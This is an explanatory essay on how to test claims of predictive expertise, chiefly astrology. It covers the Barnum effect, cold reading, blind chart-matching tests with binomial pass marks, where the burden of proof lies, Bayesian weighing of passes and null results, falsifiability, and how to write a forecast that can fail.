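# Testing claimed predictive expertise: the onus of proof, falsifiable predictions and the selection of practitioners in blind tests

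## What astrologers claim and how a blind test works

Predictive expertise is the ability to foretell events, or to describe people one has never met, better than a stated baseline such as guessing. Astrologers, professional forecasters of elections and wars, and companies that sell advice from AI systems all say they have it. A blind test checks the claim by asking the person questions without giving them access to the answers, then counting how many replies are correct. The claimant is the person or organisation that says it, or its method, can predict or advise better than the baseline. A practitioner is someone who presents themselves as able to use the method.

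Astrology is a good case to learn from because it has been tested many times and its practitioners have argued back. In *An Indian Test of Indian Astrology*, the astronomer Jayant Narlikar puts the number of controlled tests in the West at several hundred.

### The natal chart and what astrologers do with it

To astrologers, a horoscope is a diagram of where the sun, moon and planets stand, as seen from one place at one moment, against a ring of 12 imaginary sectors called houses. Carlson (1983), in *Double-Blind Test of Astrology*, adds that it usually comes with a table of the angles between the planets. A horoscope for the place and moment of a person's birth is called a natal chart. The arithmetic is laborious by hand, but a computer does it in seconds, and two astrologers who use the same system will get the same chart from the same birth data.

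Astrologers' claimed skill is in interpreting charts. Greenberg and Ferretti (2024), in *Can astrologers truly gain insights about people from entire astrological charts?*, describe the basics on which many astrologers agree. Each house stands for an area of life, such as money, which some astrologers assign to the second house. Each house also has a sign of the zodiac, which influences that area. A planet then affects the house and sign in which it falls. For example, some astrologers believe that Mars in the third house influences how a person communicates.

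Most people meet astrology in a much simpler form, the newspaper column, which uses only the sun sign. This is the one of the 12 zodiac signs in which the sun stood at birth, and readers can find theirs from their birthday alone. *Sun sign columns* (Dean and Mather, 1996) gives "Virgo -- romance improves after the 16th" as a typical entry and traces newspaper astrology to August 1930, when the London *Sunday Express* asked R. H. Naylor for the horoscope of the newborn Princess Margaret. Naylor's forecasts went by birth date, and a rival paper introduced forecasts for each sign a few years later. By 1975, about 1,250 of the 1,500 newspapers in the United States ran a daily column.

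Many astrologers dislike newspaper sun-sign columns. In a 1967 survey of 213 German astrologers, cited by Dean and Mather, 49% wanted them banned. Charles Harvey, then president of the Astrological Association in Britain, wrote that sun-sign forecasts in the press had "no relation to any kind of astrological fact or tradition", though he defended simple character sketches by sun sign as a fair popular introduction. According to *History of the Faculty*, the founders of the Faculty of Astrological Studies, a London school for astrologers, set it up in 1948 because the columns had made astrology popular while nobody could study it properly anywhere. A failed newspaper forecast is therefore a poor test of what these astrologers say they can do.

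Western astrologers usually offer a reading of character from the whole chart. Carlson worded the claim with the help of astrologers: the positions of the planets at birth can be used to work out a person's general traits and tendencies and indicate the main issues the person is likely to face. Astrologers are more reserved about events. They generally learn that the stars do not fix a person's fate, which makes astrology poorly suited to predicting what will happen.

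Indian astrologers hold the opposite view. According to Narlikar, a competent astrologer is expected to forecast events, and clients would reject a reading about their personality and motives. Clients ask whether to apply for a job, or what day to marry. Indian astrologers also draw their charts differently. They measure the signs against the stars instead of the seasons, which by now shifts the signs by nearly a whole sign. They leave out Uranus, Neptune and Pluto, and include the two points where the moon's path crosses the sun's. The difference in subject matters more for designing a test than the difference in charts, because a forecast of a yes-or-no event is easy to score, whereas a reading of character has to be checked against some independent record of what the person is like.

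### Satisfied clients and remembered successes

French, Fowler and colleagues (1991) note in *Belief in Astrology* that most people who have a horoscope cast find that it describes them accurately. Astrologers rely heavily on this. The psychologist Ray Hyman (1977) observed in *Cold Reading* that the defenders of astrology he had met almost never cited evidence for the theory. They believed in it because it "works", by which they meant that the readings felt right.

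Readings can feel right even when they contain no information about the client. The psychologist Bertram Forer gave the classic demonstration in *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949). A night-club graphologist, who read character from handwriting, had told Forer that clients' agreement proved the method worked. Forer replied that a psychologist could give a reading blindfolded and get just as much agreement, and then tried something similar on a class of 39 students.

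The students filled in a questionnaire about their interests and hopes. A week later each received a typed personality sketch with his or her name on it. The sketches were identical, with 13 statements that Forer had taken largely from a newsstand astrology book, such as "Security is one of your major goals in life." Forer had seated the students two places apart so that none could see a neighbour's copy. The students rated how well the sketch revealed their basic characteristics on a scale from 0 to 5, and 34 of the 39 gave it a 4 or a 5. On average they marked 10.2 of the 13 statements as true of themselves. The least impressed student accepted only five statements and gave the sketch a 2, but rated the questionnaire at 4.

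Forer's explanation was that such statements are true of the client and of nearly everyone else. Thirty-eight of the 39 students agreed that they tended to be critical of themselves. People differ more in how strongly they have a trait than in whether they have it, and a client who reads "you are critical of yourself" cannot see how other people would answer. Psychologists now speak of the Forer effect, or the Barnum effect, after the circus showman P. T. Barnum, whose formula, according to SciTechDaily, was to have "a little something for everyone". Subjective validation is the wider habit of accepting a statement as correct because it means something to us personally.

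The Barnum effect still occurs. In *Getting Students Interested in Psychological Measurement by Experiencing the Barnum Effect* (2024), 2,269 psychology students took a fake personality test online; 85% rated its effectiveness above the neutral point, and 77% were willing to use it in their future work. Sun-sign descriptions can easily produce the same effect. Dean and Mather list the traits associated with the 12 signs, from assertive and possessive to detached and impressionable, and point out that everyone behaves in each of these ways at some time.

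A reader who meets the client in person can do better than stock phrases by using cold reading, the art of persuading a stranger that one knows all about them. According to the Psi Encyclopedia's *Cold Reading*, the term comes from the customer who walks in "cold", unknown to the fortune-teller. In Hyman's account, the reader sizes up the client's clothes, hands, posture and speech, then opens with general remarks about love, money or health and watches the client's face for a reaction. When a remark gets one, the reader follows it up. The client relaxes and starts to explain, and some minutes later the reader repeats the same details as insights.

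Hyman's example is a woman who visited a character reader in the 1930s wearing a wedding ring, expensive jewellery, a cheap black dress and shoes of a kind then sold for people with foot trouble. The reader correctly guessed that her husband had recently died and left her without money, that she now worked on her feet, and that she had an offer of marriage and felt guilty about accepting so soon.

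None of this requires dishonesty. Hyman read palms as a teenager to earn money. He began as a sceptic but became a firm believer because clients kept confirming what he told them. Then a friend who performed as a mentalist suggested telling a few clients the opposite of what their palms indicated. Hyman tried it, and those readings succeeded just as well. Dean and Kelly, in *Artifacts in reasoning*, report that Dean found the same with astrology, where clients accepted readings that reversed the chart as readily as authentic ones. They also quote a British astrologer's remark that "Some of the best readings have been with wrong charts".

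Astrologers' failures also often go uncounted. B. V. Raman, who edited India's leading astrological monthly, wrote that England had to declare war on Germany in 1939 when Saturn was in Aries. Narlikar looked up the other dates and found that Saturn was also in Aries in 1909 and 1968, when little happened beyond some royal visits abroad. Dean and Kelly describe how the astrologer Robin Heath took two ominous planetary alignments of August 2000, searched four British newspapers for the same days, and found a dozen major stories to match, including a sunken submarine and a sex scandal. Heath did not check whether some other week would have matched as well, although newspapers report disasters in most weeks. In 1941 the British survey organisation Mass-Observation found that wrong forecasts did little to disillusion readers of astrology columns, largely because they enjoyed expecting something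 good even if it never came.

Clients would agree with vague remarks whether or not a chart holds real information, so they would be about as satisfied in either case. Their satisfaction is therefore not evidence for or against astrology.

### A small blind test

A test of astrology has to keep the practitioner from seeing the client, rule out vague answers and count every miss. A matching test does all three. The practitioner must pick the right person for a chart, or the right chart for a person, from a set that includes wrong options.

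Suppose that 12 volunteers write at length about their lives and characters. For each volunteer, an astrologer reads what the volunteer wrote and tries to pick that person's natal chart from a set of five. The organisers make the other four charts, the decoys, from random dates, times and places of birth. Greenberg and Ferretti used this design with 152 astrologers.

The hit rate is the share of answers that are right. The chance rate is the share that guessing would get right on average, here one in five, or 20%. Over 12 questions a guesser will therefore get 12 × 1/5 = 2.4 right on average. Actual guessers scatter around that figure. The probability of exactly *k* right answers is

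C(12, *k*) × (1/5)^*k* × (4/5)^(12 − *k*),

where C(12, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the 12 questions come out right. About 7% of guessers get none, 28% get two, 24% get three, and roughly one in fifty gets six or more. A score of five may look like a modest talent, but 5% of people who know nothing will get exactly that.

The test should also be double-blind, meaning that neither the astrologer nor anyone who deals with the astrologer knows the right answers until all answers are in. An organiser who knows which chart is real can give it away with a glance or a pause, much as Hyman's clients did. To prevent this, Carlson used a random five-digit code for each subject, and only Richard Muller, a physics professor, held the list that matched codes to people.

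The pass mark is the number of right answers, fixed in advance, at which the claim counts as supported. Choosing it involves two probabilities. The false-positive rate is the probability that someone who is guessing reaches the pass mark. Power is the probability that someone with the claimed skill reaches it, so it depends on how much skill is claimed. The following table applies the formula above to three possible pass marks, replacing 1/5 with the astrologer's own hit rate in the last two columns.

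| Pass mark (out of 12) | False-positive rate | Power if the true hit rate is 50% | Power if the true hit rate is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.9% | 61% | over 99.9% |
| 8 | 0.06% | 19% | 99.6% |
| 11 | 0.00002% | 0.3% | 66% |

Greenberg and Ferretti set a pass mark of 11 for a single astrologer and offered $1,000 to the first to reach it. A guesser would reach it about once in five million attempts, so a pass would have been hard to attribute to luck. But so strict a mark also misses real skill, as the third column shows. An astrologer who could pick the right chart half the time would have a remarkable ability, yet would still score below 11 about 997 times in 1,000. A lower mark would pass more astrologers with real skill, but also more lucky guessers. Asking more questions or averaging the scores of a whole group can reduce this trade-off.

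### What people dispute

The losing side tends to object to a test, however carefully the organisers work. Carlson described this pattern in 1983. Scientists dismissed the favourable tests of astrology for poor technique, and astrologers dismissed the unfavourable ones for testing a scientist's idea of astrology rather than what reputable astrologers practise. Carlson thought both complaints were valid.

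Critics say the onus of proof is on the astrologer, meaning that astrological claims should not be accepted unless astrologers supply evidence for them. The astrologer Francis O'Neill replies in *Get Real About Astrology* that most critics have never studied the subject, and that it is pointless to seek endorsement from orthodox science, which starts from an opposing view of the world. McRitchie (2016), in *Clearing the Logjam in Astrological Research*, makes the same demand of critics, objecting that Dean and Kelly give no evidence for their claim that tricks of reasoning explain the astrologer's experience. It is fair to demand evidence from anyone who asserts that cold reading explains a particular success, but it is less clear that the demand applies to someone who is merely unpersuaded.

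People also dispute whether the test represented the claim fairly. Astrologers do not pick one chart from five in their consultations. The decoys may have resembled the real chart, or the volunteers may have described themselves badly. Sometimes people object to the organisers. When Narlikar and colleagues prepared a test in the Indian city of Pune, local astrological societies protested that sceptics had collected the data, and tried to talk other astrologers out of taking part.

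A defender of astrology can accept the test's design and score and still object that the participants were not real astrologers. This objection is often convenient, but it is not absurd. Carlson remarked that astrologers, like scientists, do not hold all their colleagues in equal esteem. Some volunteers may be impostors, who take part as practitioners but lack the skill that genuine practitioners are said to have. Impostors may not know that they lack it. Hyman, for example, had grateful clients and complete faith in palmistry. If impostors make up much of the sample, they will pull the average score towards the chance rate, even if a few of the other participants can do what they claim. The organisers can answer the objection only with a qualification check, a rule for deciding who counts as a practitioner, which both sides must accept before anyone sees a score.

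## Why the claimant has to supply the proof

Critics are right to place the onus of proof on the astrologer, but some of the usual reasons for this are poor. If an astrologer supplies no evidence, other people have no reason to accept the claim, but they need not conclude that it is false, although some critics suppose they must.

### Plausibility and the cost of a mistake

In *Prove it! The Burden of Proof Game in Science vs. Pseudoscience Disputes*, the philosophers Pigliucci and Boudry (2013) distinguish two grounds for putting the onus of proof on one side. An evidential onus falls on whoever defends the position that is less plausible given what people already know. A prudential onus falls on one side because a mistake in its favour would do more harm than the opposite mistake. Criminal courts, for example, make the prosecutor prove guilt because convicting an innocent person seems worse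 than acquitting a guilty one.

Sceptics often give a simpler rule, that the onus lies on whoever makes the "positive" claim. Pigliucci and Boudry reject this rule, partly because rewording can turn a positive claim into a negative one. "Some astrologers can match charts to people" means the same as "It is false that no astrologer can match charts to people." The rule also sometimes gives the wrong answer. The claim that the Nazis used the poison gas Zyklon B in their camps is positive, but the evidence for it is so strong that the onus now lies on anyone who denies it.

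Astrologers have to supply the proof because their claim fits badly with the rest of what we know. Physicists and biologists know of no way the positions of the planets at birth could shape a person's character. Western and Indian astrologers also disagree about where the signs begin.

Plausibility should be judged on the exact claim, though, not on the ideas associated with it. The sociologist Marcello Truzzi, in *On the Extraordinary* (1978), discusses Michel Gauquelin, a French researcher who reported correlations between planetary positions at birth and people's later careers. Gauquelin presented only the correlations, with no theory of how the planets might cause anything. Truzzi was surprised that a leading critic found them harder to believe than telepathy, and attributed the critic's view to their association with traditional astrology.

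The prudential onus is harder to place. Dare and Kingsbury (2008), in *Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place*, give the example of a handyman who is offered a borrowed ladder. The handyman may reasonably ask for an assurance that the ladder is safe, since a fall would be much worse than an uncleaned gutter. A client who is about to turn down a job on an astrologer's advice is in a similar position. But a client who pays a small fee for an hour's conversation risks little, and the astrologer can reply that ignoring a true warning would be worse than losing the fee.

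Pigliucci and Boudry see the same difficulty in Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because wrongly disbelieving would bring eternal damnation. The size of the penalty comes from the theology in dispute. A client can use the consequences of a mistake to decide how much evidence to ask for before acting, but those consequences have no bearing on whether astrology works. The evidential onus therefore matters more here.

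### Who can produce the evidence

There are also practical reasons to ask the claimant for proof. An astrologer, unlike a critic, has the charts and the rules for reading them and, if the claim is true, can repeat the reading on request. Dare and Kingsbury point out that most countries likewise make taxpayers prove their own income, although the penalties resemble those of criminal law, because taxpayers know the facts and keep the records. Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster (2012), in *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness*, add that this is efficient, because the person who holds the evidence can share it more quickly than everyone else can find it.

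A critic could never prove that no astrologer can read a chart, because that would require testing every astrologer, including those who have yet to take up the subject. Greenberg and Ferretti tested 152, but any other astrologer could still claim to use a better method. By contrast, one astrologer who passed a strict and secure test would be enough to establish that somebody can do it. Pigliucci and Boudry describe putting the burden of proof on sceptics as a mug's game, in which believers keep producing new challenges and sceptics must answer all of them.

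Some claims cannot be refuted, and the philosopher Karl Popper criticized astrology for this reason. Aijaz and colleagues imagine someone who says that the Crimean War was faked and dismisses any document that shows otherwise as fake too. Trying to refute this person would waste time, but it might be useful to ask for evidence that the war was faked.

Dare and Kingsbury note, however, that the law often leaves it to the buyer of a used car to find any faults, although the seller knows the car much better. The buyer has a motive to look for faults, while the seller has a motive to keep quiet about them. Laws that require advertisers to substantiate their claims put some of the work back on the seller. Astrologers know their own methods but also have a motive to remember their successes, so it makes sense for the astrologer to supply the predictions and for somebody else to hold the answers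 and do the scoring.

### How much one success is worth

Truzzi's 1978 article contains the rule "An extraordinary claim requires extraordinary proof", which the astronomer Carl Sagan later made famous in a slightly different form. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, turns this into arithmetic. Bayarri, Benjamin and colleagues (2016), in *Rejection odds and rejection ratios*, write it for a test with a pass mark as follows:

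odds after a pass = odds before the test × (power ÷ false-positive rate).

Suppose we give an astrologer's claim a probability of 1 in 1,000 before the test, or odds of 1 to 999. The test has 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate. A pass multiplies the odds by 0.80 ÷ 0.05 = 16. The new odds are 16 to 999, a probability of 16 ÷ 1,015, or about 1.6%.

This probability is low, even though guessers usually fail the test, because nearly all claims this doubtful are false. If one in 1,000 such claims is true, that one will probably pass, but so will about 50 of the 999 false ones, by luck. Someone who hears only that a claim has passed should therefore expect it to be false. The same pass would raise a claim's probability of being true from 50% to 94%.

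Ordinary evidence is enough for this calculation. Deming (2016) makes the same point about the slogan in *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?*, arguing that extraordinary evidence is ordinary evidence in very large amounts. An astrologer can supply it by passing more tests. If the tests are independent, each further pass multiplies the odds by 16.

| Passes in a row | Starting at 1 in 10 | Starting at 1 in 1,000 | Starting at 1 in 1 million |
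|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 1.6% | 0.002% |
| 2 | 97% | 20% | 0.03% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 80% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 99.99% | 98.5% | 6% |
| 5 | over 99.99% | 99.9% | 51% |

Someone who starts by giving the claim a 1 in 1,000 chance of being true should think it probably true after three passes and be close to certain after five. By then the astrologer has met the onus, and anyone who still denies the claim has to explain why. Pigliucci and Boudry think this has happened with climate change, where the scientists who said that people were warming the planet once bore the onus and have since met it.

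The astrologer can also meet the burden of proof with one much stricter test. In 2007 a group of geneticists looked for links between genes and common diseases, a field where few earlier findings had held up. As Bayarri and colleagues explain, the group put the odds of any one link at 1 to 100,000 and assumed 50% power. It wanted odds of 10 to 1 in favor of a link before announcing it, which by the formula requires a false-positive rate of 0.00005%. The group reported 21 links by this standard, and other researchers have confirmed nearly all of them.

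A pass can be weaker evidence than the table suggests for three reasons. The first is that the score may barely pass. The factor of 16 is an average over all passing scores, and a narrow pass counts for less. Bayarri and colleagues calculate that a result that guessers would equal or beat exactly 5% of the time multiplies the odds by at most about 2.5.

Another is selective reporting. Three passes are much less impressive if they came from ten attempts rather than three. *Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) gives a formula for this. Someone who starts by giving a claim a 1 in 1,000 chance of being true, and learns only that at least three tests out of ten succeeded, should raise that chance to about 8%, not 80%. Unreported failures are a problem in ordinary science too. In a debate published as *Extraordinary claims, extraordinary evidence?*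 (Shiffrin, Matzke and colleagues, 2021), the psychologist E.-J. Wagenmakers describes an attempt to repeat 31 studies from a leading journal of social psychology. Thirty of the original studies had found a statistically significant effect, but only six of the repeats did.

The last is leakage, which is any way the answer reaches the astrologer other than through the claimed skill. Greenberg and Ferretti set a pass mark of 11 out of 12. If the claimed hit rate is 90%, a pass multiplies the odds that the claim is true by more than three million. But if there is a 1% chance that the answers got out, a person with no skill would pass about once in 100 attempts instead of once in five million, and a pass multiplies the odds by only about 66. That raises the probability of a claim from 1 in 1,000 to about 6%. Beyond a certain point, guarding the answers is a better use of effort than raising the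 pass mark. Repeating the test will not help much either if the same leak could affect every repetition.

### Burdens on critics and on defenders

A critic could abuse this last point by assuming enough leakage to explain away any result. In a similar dispute about medical research, *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) used a mathematical model to argue for its title claim. Goodman and Greenland (2007) replied that the model reduced the value of evidence so severely that no study could provide more than modest support for a finding. The argument was therefore partly circular. A critic who says that an astrologer's answers leaked should likewise give some evidence that they did, or could have.

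Pigliucci and Boudry describe such duties with a distinction between global and local burdens of proof, taken from Henry Prakken's work on legal argument. The global burden is to prove what a person ultimately wants to establish, and it stays with that person throughout the discussion. Local burdens apply to particular steps in the argument and pass back and forth. In a dispute about astrology, the astrologer has the global burden of showing that charts contain information about people. But a critic who says that astrology has been disproved, or that a certain astrologer cheated, takes on a local burden for that new claim.

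Truzzi pressed this point against his fellow sceptics. He had helped to found the main American sceptics' organisation in 1976, but stopped editing its magazine a year later after disagreements with the rest of the board. In his journal *Zetetic Scholar* (1987) he wrote that a true sceptic regards an extraordinary claim as "not proved rather than disproved". Such a person asserts nothing and so has nothing to prove. But a critic who says that a positive result came from an error in the experiment must show that the error could produce such a result and probably did. Truzzi called critics who ignored this "pseudo-skeptics", and complained that some of them concluded that a subject had cheated after showing only that the subject had an opportunity to. Such an opportunity makes the result much weaker as evidence, but does not show that the claim is false. By the same distinction, McRitchie could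 fairly demand evidence from Dean and Kelly, who had made a claim of their own, but not from someone who merely remains unconvinced.

Sceptics sometimes offer explanations they have not checked. In *Do extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence?*, an essay on Truzzi, Pigliucci recalls the strange lights that a Mexican military aircraft filmed near Campeche in March 2004. Various experts confidently but wrongly attributed them to meteor fragments, electrical flares in the atmosphere, sparks of plasma or weather balloons. Robert Sheaffer, a sceptic who investigated, found that the lights were flares from a group of oil wells.

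Pigliucci thinks Truzzi was right about this but wrong to say that a sceptic must always be neutral. Neutrality makes sense when someone claims that the number of stars visible from Rome tonight is even, but less sense when someone makes the thousandth report of telepathy. The Bayesian calculation supports Pigliucci, since a person who gives a claim a probability of 1 in 1,000 is not neutral about it. But that person should be ready to give grounds for the figure.

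An astrologer who says that participants failed a test because they were impostors also has to prove that claim. It might be true, but the astrologer has to say what distinguishes genuine practitioners and show that the participants lacked it. Better still, the astrologer could produce genuine practitioners who pass. If failing is the only thing that distinguishes the impostors, no test could count against astrologers' claimed expertise.

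### Objections to an unequal burden

Dare and Kingsbury argue that unequal burdens are much rarer than textbooks suggest. Courts, debating contests and safety inspections use unequal burdens because these institutions aim at something besides the truth, such as protecting people's rights. When people only want to find out what is true, everyone should give reasons for what they assert, with a few exceptions such as the tax case. Dare and Kingsbury warn that favouring a default position can hold back a correct idea. In 1983 two Australian doctors, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, began reporting research linking stomach ulcers to a bacterium. Most specialists blamed excess acid and dismissed the work. Marshall and Warren ran a double-blind trial of antibiotics in 1988, but the US National Institutes of Health did not endorse the treatment until 1994.

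On this view, an established theory only seems to be exempt from the onus, because its supporters can point to evidence gathered long ago, while a newcomer still has to gather some. This is a good objection to a critic who treats the falsehood of astrology as a default that needs no support, but it does much less to excuse the astrologer. Aijaz and colleagues distinguish the duty to have evidence for one's beliefs, which falls equally on everyone who simply wants the truth, from the duty to provide it in a discussion. The second duty often falls unequally, and two of the reasons they give, improbable claims and privileged access to the evidence, apply to astrologers. The Bayesian formula also applies equally to both sides. It compares how likely the result is if the claim is true with how likely it is if the claim is false, so the astrologer is at a disadvantage only in the starting odds.

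Pigliucci and Boudry would let the consensus of relevant experts set the starting odds. They anticipate the reply that astrologers are the experts on astrology, and answer that astrologers have not yet persuaded the rest of the scientific community that they have any expertise. This is unlikely to impress an astrologer, since the people who doubt astrology would also decide how much evidence it needs, and the ulcer case shows that such doubters can be wrong.

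There are better ways to deal with this than appealing to authority. One, which *Reverse‐Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis* recommends, is to run the calculation backwards to find the starting probability a person would need to be convinced by the result. After one pass worth a factor of 16, a person must have started above 1 in 17 to think the claim more likely true than false. The two sides can then argue about whether 1 in 17 is reasonable. Another, which *The Bayesian audit* (2026) proposes, is to try a range of starting probabilities and see how far the conclusion depends on them. The table above does this in a small way. It also shows that people who start out disagreeing will come to agree if the passes continue. After six in a row, even someone who began at 1 in a million should be 94% sure.

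This works only if the sceptic's starting probability is not absurdly low. No evidence can move a person who starts at zero. Wagenmakers and colleagues used 10^−20 as an illustration when they criticised some experiments on precognition. A sceptic who started there would need to see 17 straight passes to think the claim more likely true than false.

People also use the onus of proof as a debating trick. Pigliucci and Boudry complain that sceptics and believers often just insist that the other side has to supply the proof. A sceptic can also raise the standard after each success, and Truzzi reports that parapsychologists had come to feel that nothing would satisfy their critics. Deming says people invoke the slogan "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence" against ideas that are merely new. The best protection is for both sides to agree on the standard before the test.

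The onus on the claimant should also not become an excuse for refusing to examine a claim. The psychologist Richard Shiffrin, who opened the debate in which Wagenmakers took part, would make surprising results easy to publish but hard to establish, because he thinks strict rules at the outset would stifle progress. Wagenmakers replied that false claims are very hard to dislodge once they are in print, and gave the example of the discredited study that linked vaccination to autism. Both, however, would want more than one success before accepting a surprising claim.

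Sinnott-Armstrong (2026), in *Burden of Proof in Philosophy*, is more pessimistic. He argues that it doesn't help to assign the burden by the form of a claim, by how strongly people believe it, or by the consequences of error. This is a serious problem for philosophers, who often have no other way to settle a dispute. It matters less for astrology, because a claim to match charts with people can be tested. The onus then determines only what to believe before the test and how much a success should count for.

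### What a null result shows

If the practitioners fail to reach the pass mark, the result is null. They have not shown what they set out to show, so the claimant still has to supply the proof. Whether a null result also counts against the claim depends on how likely a person with the claimed skill was to pass.

In the test with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, a skilled astrologer fails 20% of the time and a guesser 95% of the time. A failure therefore multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.20 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.21. Someone who thought the claim as likely true as false should lower its probability to 17% after one failure and to about 1% after three. By contrast, when a single astrologer falls short of 11 out of 12, the failure is almost no evidence against an ability to pick the right chart half the time, because an astrologer with that ability would nearly always fall short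 too. It is rather stronger evidence against a claimed hit rate of 90%, at which the astrologer would fail only about a third of the time.

Pigliucci and Boudry take the same approach to the saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Gaps in the fossil record are only weak evidence against the theory of evolution, because fossils form so rarely that biologists expect gaps. The lack of a clear photograph of an alien spacecraft is stronger evidence against alien visits, because if aliens had visited frequently for decades, there should be one by now.

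A null result can make a large effect very unlikely without ruling out a small one. If astrologers choose among five charts on each of twelve questions and score no better than chance, the result can be strong evidence against a hit rate of 90%. But twelve questions are too few to distinguish a hit rate of 22% from the 20% expected from guessing. If the astrologers never said how often they expected to be right, they can always claim a smaller effect afterwards, and the critic cannot say exactly what the test has refuted.

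## Turning a claim into a prediction that can fail

A test can count against astrologers only if they have said what should happen if they are right. Popper thought they avoided doing this. Other writers have replied that astrologers made plenty of definite predictions, and that the problem was how they responded when those predictions failed.

### Popper, Kuhn and Thagard on astrology

Popper (1957) argues in the lecture *Science* that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would refute it, a property he called falsifiability. He traces this view to a comparison he made in Vienna in 1919. An expedition under the astronomer Arthur Eddington had just tested Einstein's theory of gravity by photographing stars during an eclipse. The theory implied that stars close to the sun would appear shifted slightly away from it, and the photographs could have shown no shift. In the same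 year Popper described a child's case to the psychologist Alfred Adler, who had never seen the child but immediately explained the case by his theory of inferiority feelings. Popper could think of no human behaviour that Adler's theory would fail to explain. He also thought astrologers worded their prophecies so vaguely that they could explain away any result, which he called "a typical soothsayer's trick".

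The historian of science Thomas Kuhn disagreed, in an essay in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970). In the centuries when educated people respected astrology, its practitioners made many predictions that "categorically failed", and they admitted it. They explained that forecasting one person's life was very complex, that the astronomical tables were poor, and that few people knew the moment of their birth. Kuhn found nothing unscientific in these explanations, since doctors and weather forecasters say similar things. But an astronomer whose prediction failed could take new measurements or adjust the theory, whereas an astrologer faced so many possible sources of error that he could not tell from any single failure what to change. Kuhn therefore considered astrology a craft, and thought it would have remained one even if the stars did control human lives.

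The philosopher Paul Thagard (1978), in *Why Astrology is a Pseudoscience*, blamed the community of astrologers. He defined a theory as pseudoscientific if it has long made less progress than its rivals and faces many unsolved problems. Its followers must also do little to solve those problems, show no interest in comparing the theory with its rivals, and be selective about which evidence they count. One unsolved problem for astrology is that people with very different charts die together in mass disasters. By this definition, a theory can be scientific in one century and pseudoscientific in another. Thagard did not regard the definition as final, and according to *Paul Thagard's Demarcation Criteria* he proposed a different list of symptoms ten years later.

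The organisers of a test need to know whether a particular forecast can fail, but they don't have to decide whether astrology is a science. Only some forecasts are definite enough to fail. Narlikar, who later ran a controlled test of Indian astrologers, gives examples of both kinds, including several definite forecasts that turned out wrong. In 1971 most of the forecasters in *The Astrological Magazine* expected Indira Gandhi to lose India's general election, but she won with an overwhelming majority. Before the 1980 election one astrologer declared that she "can never become the Prime Minister", but she did. At a conference in the same year, the president and secretary of the Indian Astrologers Federation both forecast a war with Pakistan in 1982 and a world war by 1984.

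The magazine's editor, Raman, wrote more cautiously in 1980 that Gandhi's efforts to regain office "may misfire" and that the election "may not see a stable Government". Narlikar counts this as a failure too, and calls it a rare departure from Raman's usual vagueness. But "may" is compatible with either result, so Raman could have replied that he had only warned of a risk.

Raman made his remark about Saturn and the war of 1939 afterwards, so it is not a prediction. To turn it into one, he would have had to say which zodiac he meant and state a rule, such as "England declares war whenever Saturn is in Aries". By Narlikar's dates, that rule fails in 1909 and 1968.

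Even a definite prediction is of little use if the person making it would not count any result against the claim. Kelly (2001), in *The Concepts of Modern Astrology*, discusses a study of two areas in England which found that car thieves and their victims tended to share a sun sign. Kelly argues that astrologers would also have welcomed a tendency to have opposite signs, and that if there had been no pattern, they would have said that sun signs are too crude to show one.

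*Views of modern philosophers* summarises Patrick Curry's suggestion for reconciling Popper with Kuhn. No observation could refute astrology's central principle that events on earth correspond to the sky, but observations can refute the narrower hypotheses around it, such as the claim that people born under Leo are generous. A failed test counts against whichever hypothesis the astrologer put forward, not against the central principle. Whether an astrological claim is falsifiable therefore depends on how the astrologer words it and what the astrologer will accept as failure, both of which the two sides can settle before a test.

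### Writing the claim down

Suppose an astrologer forecasts "a difficult period for the government" next year. Nearly every government has some trouble in nearly every year, so this can hardly fail. The organisers ask what kind of difficulty the charts indicate, and the astrologer answers that ministers will leave. One forecast that comes true proves little, so the astrologer agrees to make the same forecast for 20 national governments that the organisers choose, and to name the quarter of the year in which it will happen to each. The two sides then sign an agreement like this one, in which the figures are invented:

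| What to settle | Agreed wording |
|---|---|
| Event | Ministers leave the cabinet for any reason, including death. A move to another cabinet post does not count. |
| Threshold | At least two ministers |
| Date | The quarter that the astrologer has named for that government by 1 December this year |
| Source that settles it | The government's official lists of ministers for the first and last days of the quarter |
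| Chance rate | 30%, the share of quarters in the past ten years in which this happened |
| Hit rate the astrologer expects | 80%, or 16 out of 20 |
| Result that counts as failure | Fewer than 12 right out of 20 |

Someone who names quarters at random will get about six right and reach 12 about once in 200 attempts. An astrologer who is right 80% of the time will reach 12 in 99 out of 100. A score below 12 would therefore be strong evidence against the claim in the agreement, though not against a claim of 40% accuracy.

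The chance rate usually takes the most work to establish. It depends on the threshold, since the forecast would come true by luck much more often if one departure were enough. It also depends on the form of the question. If the astrologer had to answer yes or no for a quarter that the organisers picked, a person who always answered "no" would be right 70% of the time, so the chance rate would not be 50%. The organisers should leave out any quarter with a scheduled election, because it is widely known that cabinets often change then.

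People who judge forecasts one at a time tend to forget how often a forecast would come true by chance. Before the US presidential election of 2000, according to Kelly, an astrology website asked ten prominent astrologers who would win. Four said Bush, four said Gore, and two gave no clear answer, so four would be right whether Bush or Gore won. The Pioneer's *Astrologers divided over next govt* (2019) reported that Indian astrologers were also divided. One of them, in Kanpur, put the chance of Narendra Modi's return to power at 99.9%. Modi did return, but that is weak evidence of the astrologer's skill, because others using similar methods had forecast the opposite.

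The astrologer might complain that ministers' departures are a crude measure of difficulty. That is a good reason to propose a different event before the test. But if the astrologer accepts no observable event as a measure, a client can't use the forecast to prepare for anything.

The astrologer's signature on the last row is important because help with the design is not enough. In 1990 the psychologists McGrew and McFall published a test that they had planned with the Indiana Federation of Astrologers. Six astrologers tried to match 23 charts to 23 people, using photographs and answers to a long questionnaire that the federation had written. They averaged one correct match each, exactly the average for random matching. The federation then said, according to the McGill Office for Science and Society's *How Astrology Escaped the Pull of Science*, that astrology "may not always give quantifiable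 results but it works nonetheless". A signature would have made clear that the federation was taking back something it had agreed to, though it would not have prevented anyone from saying this.

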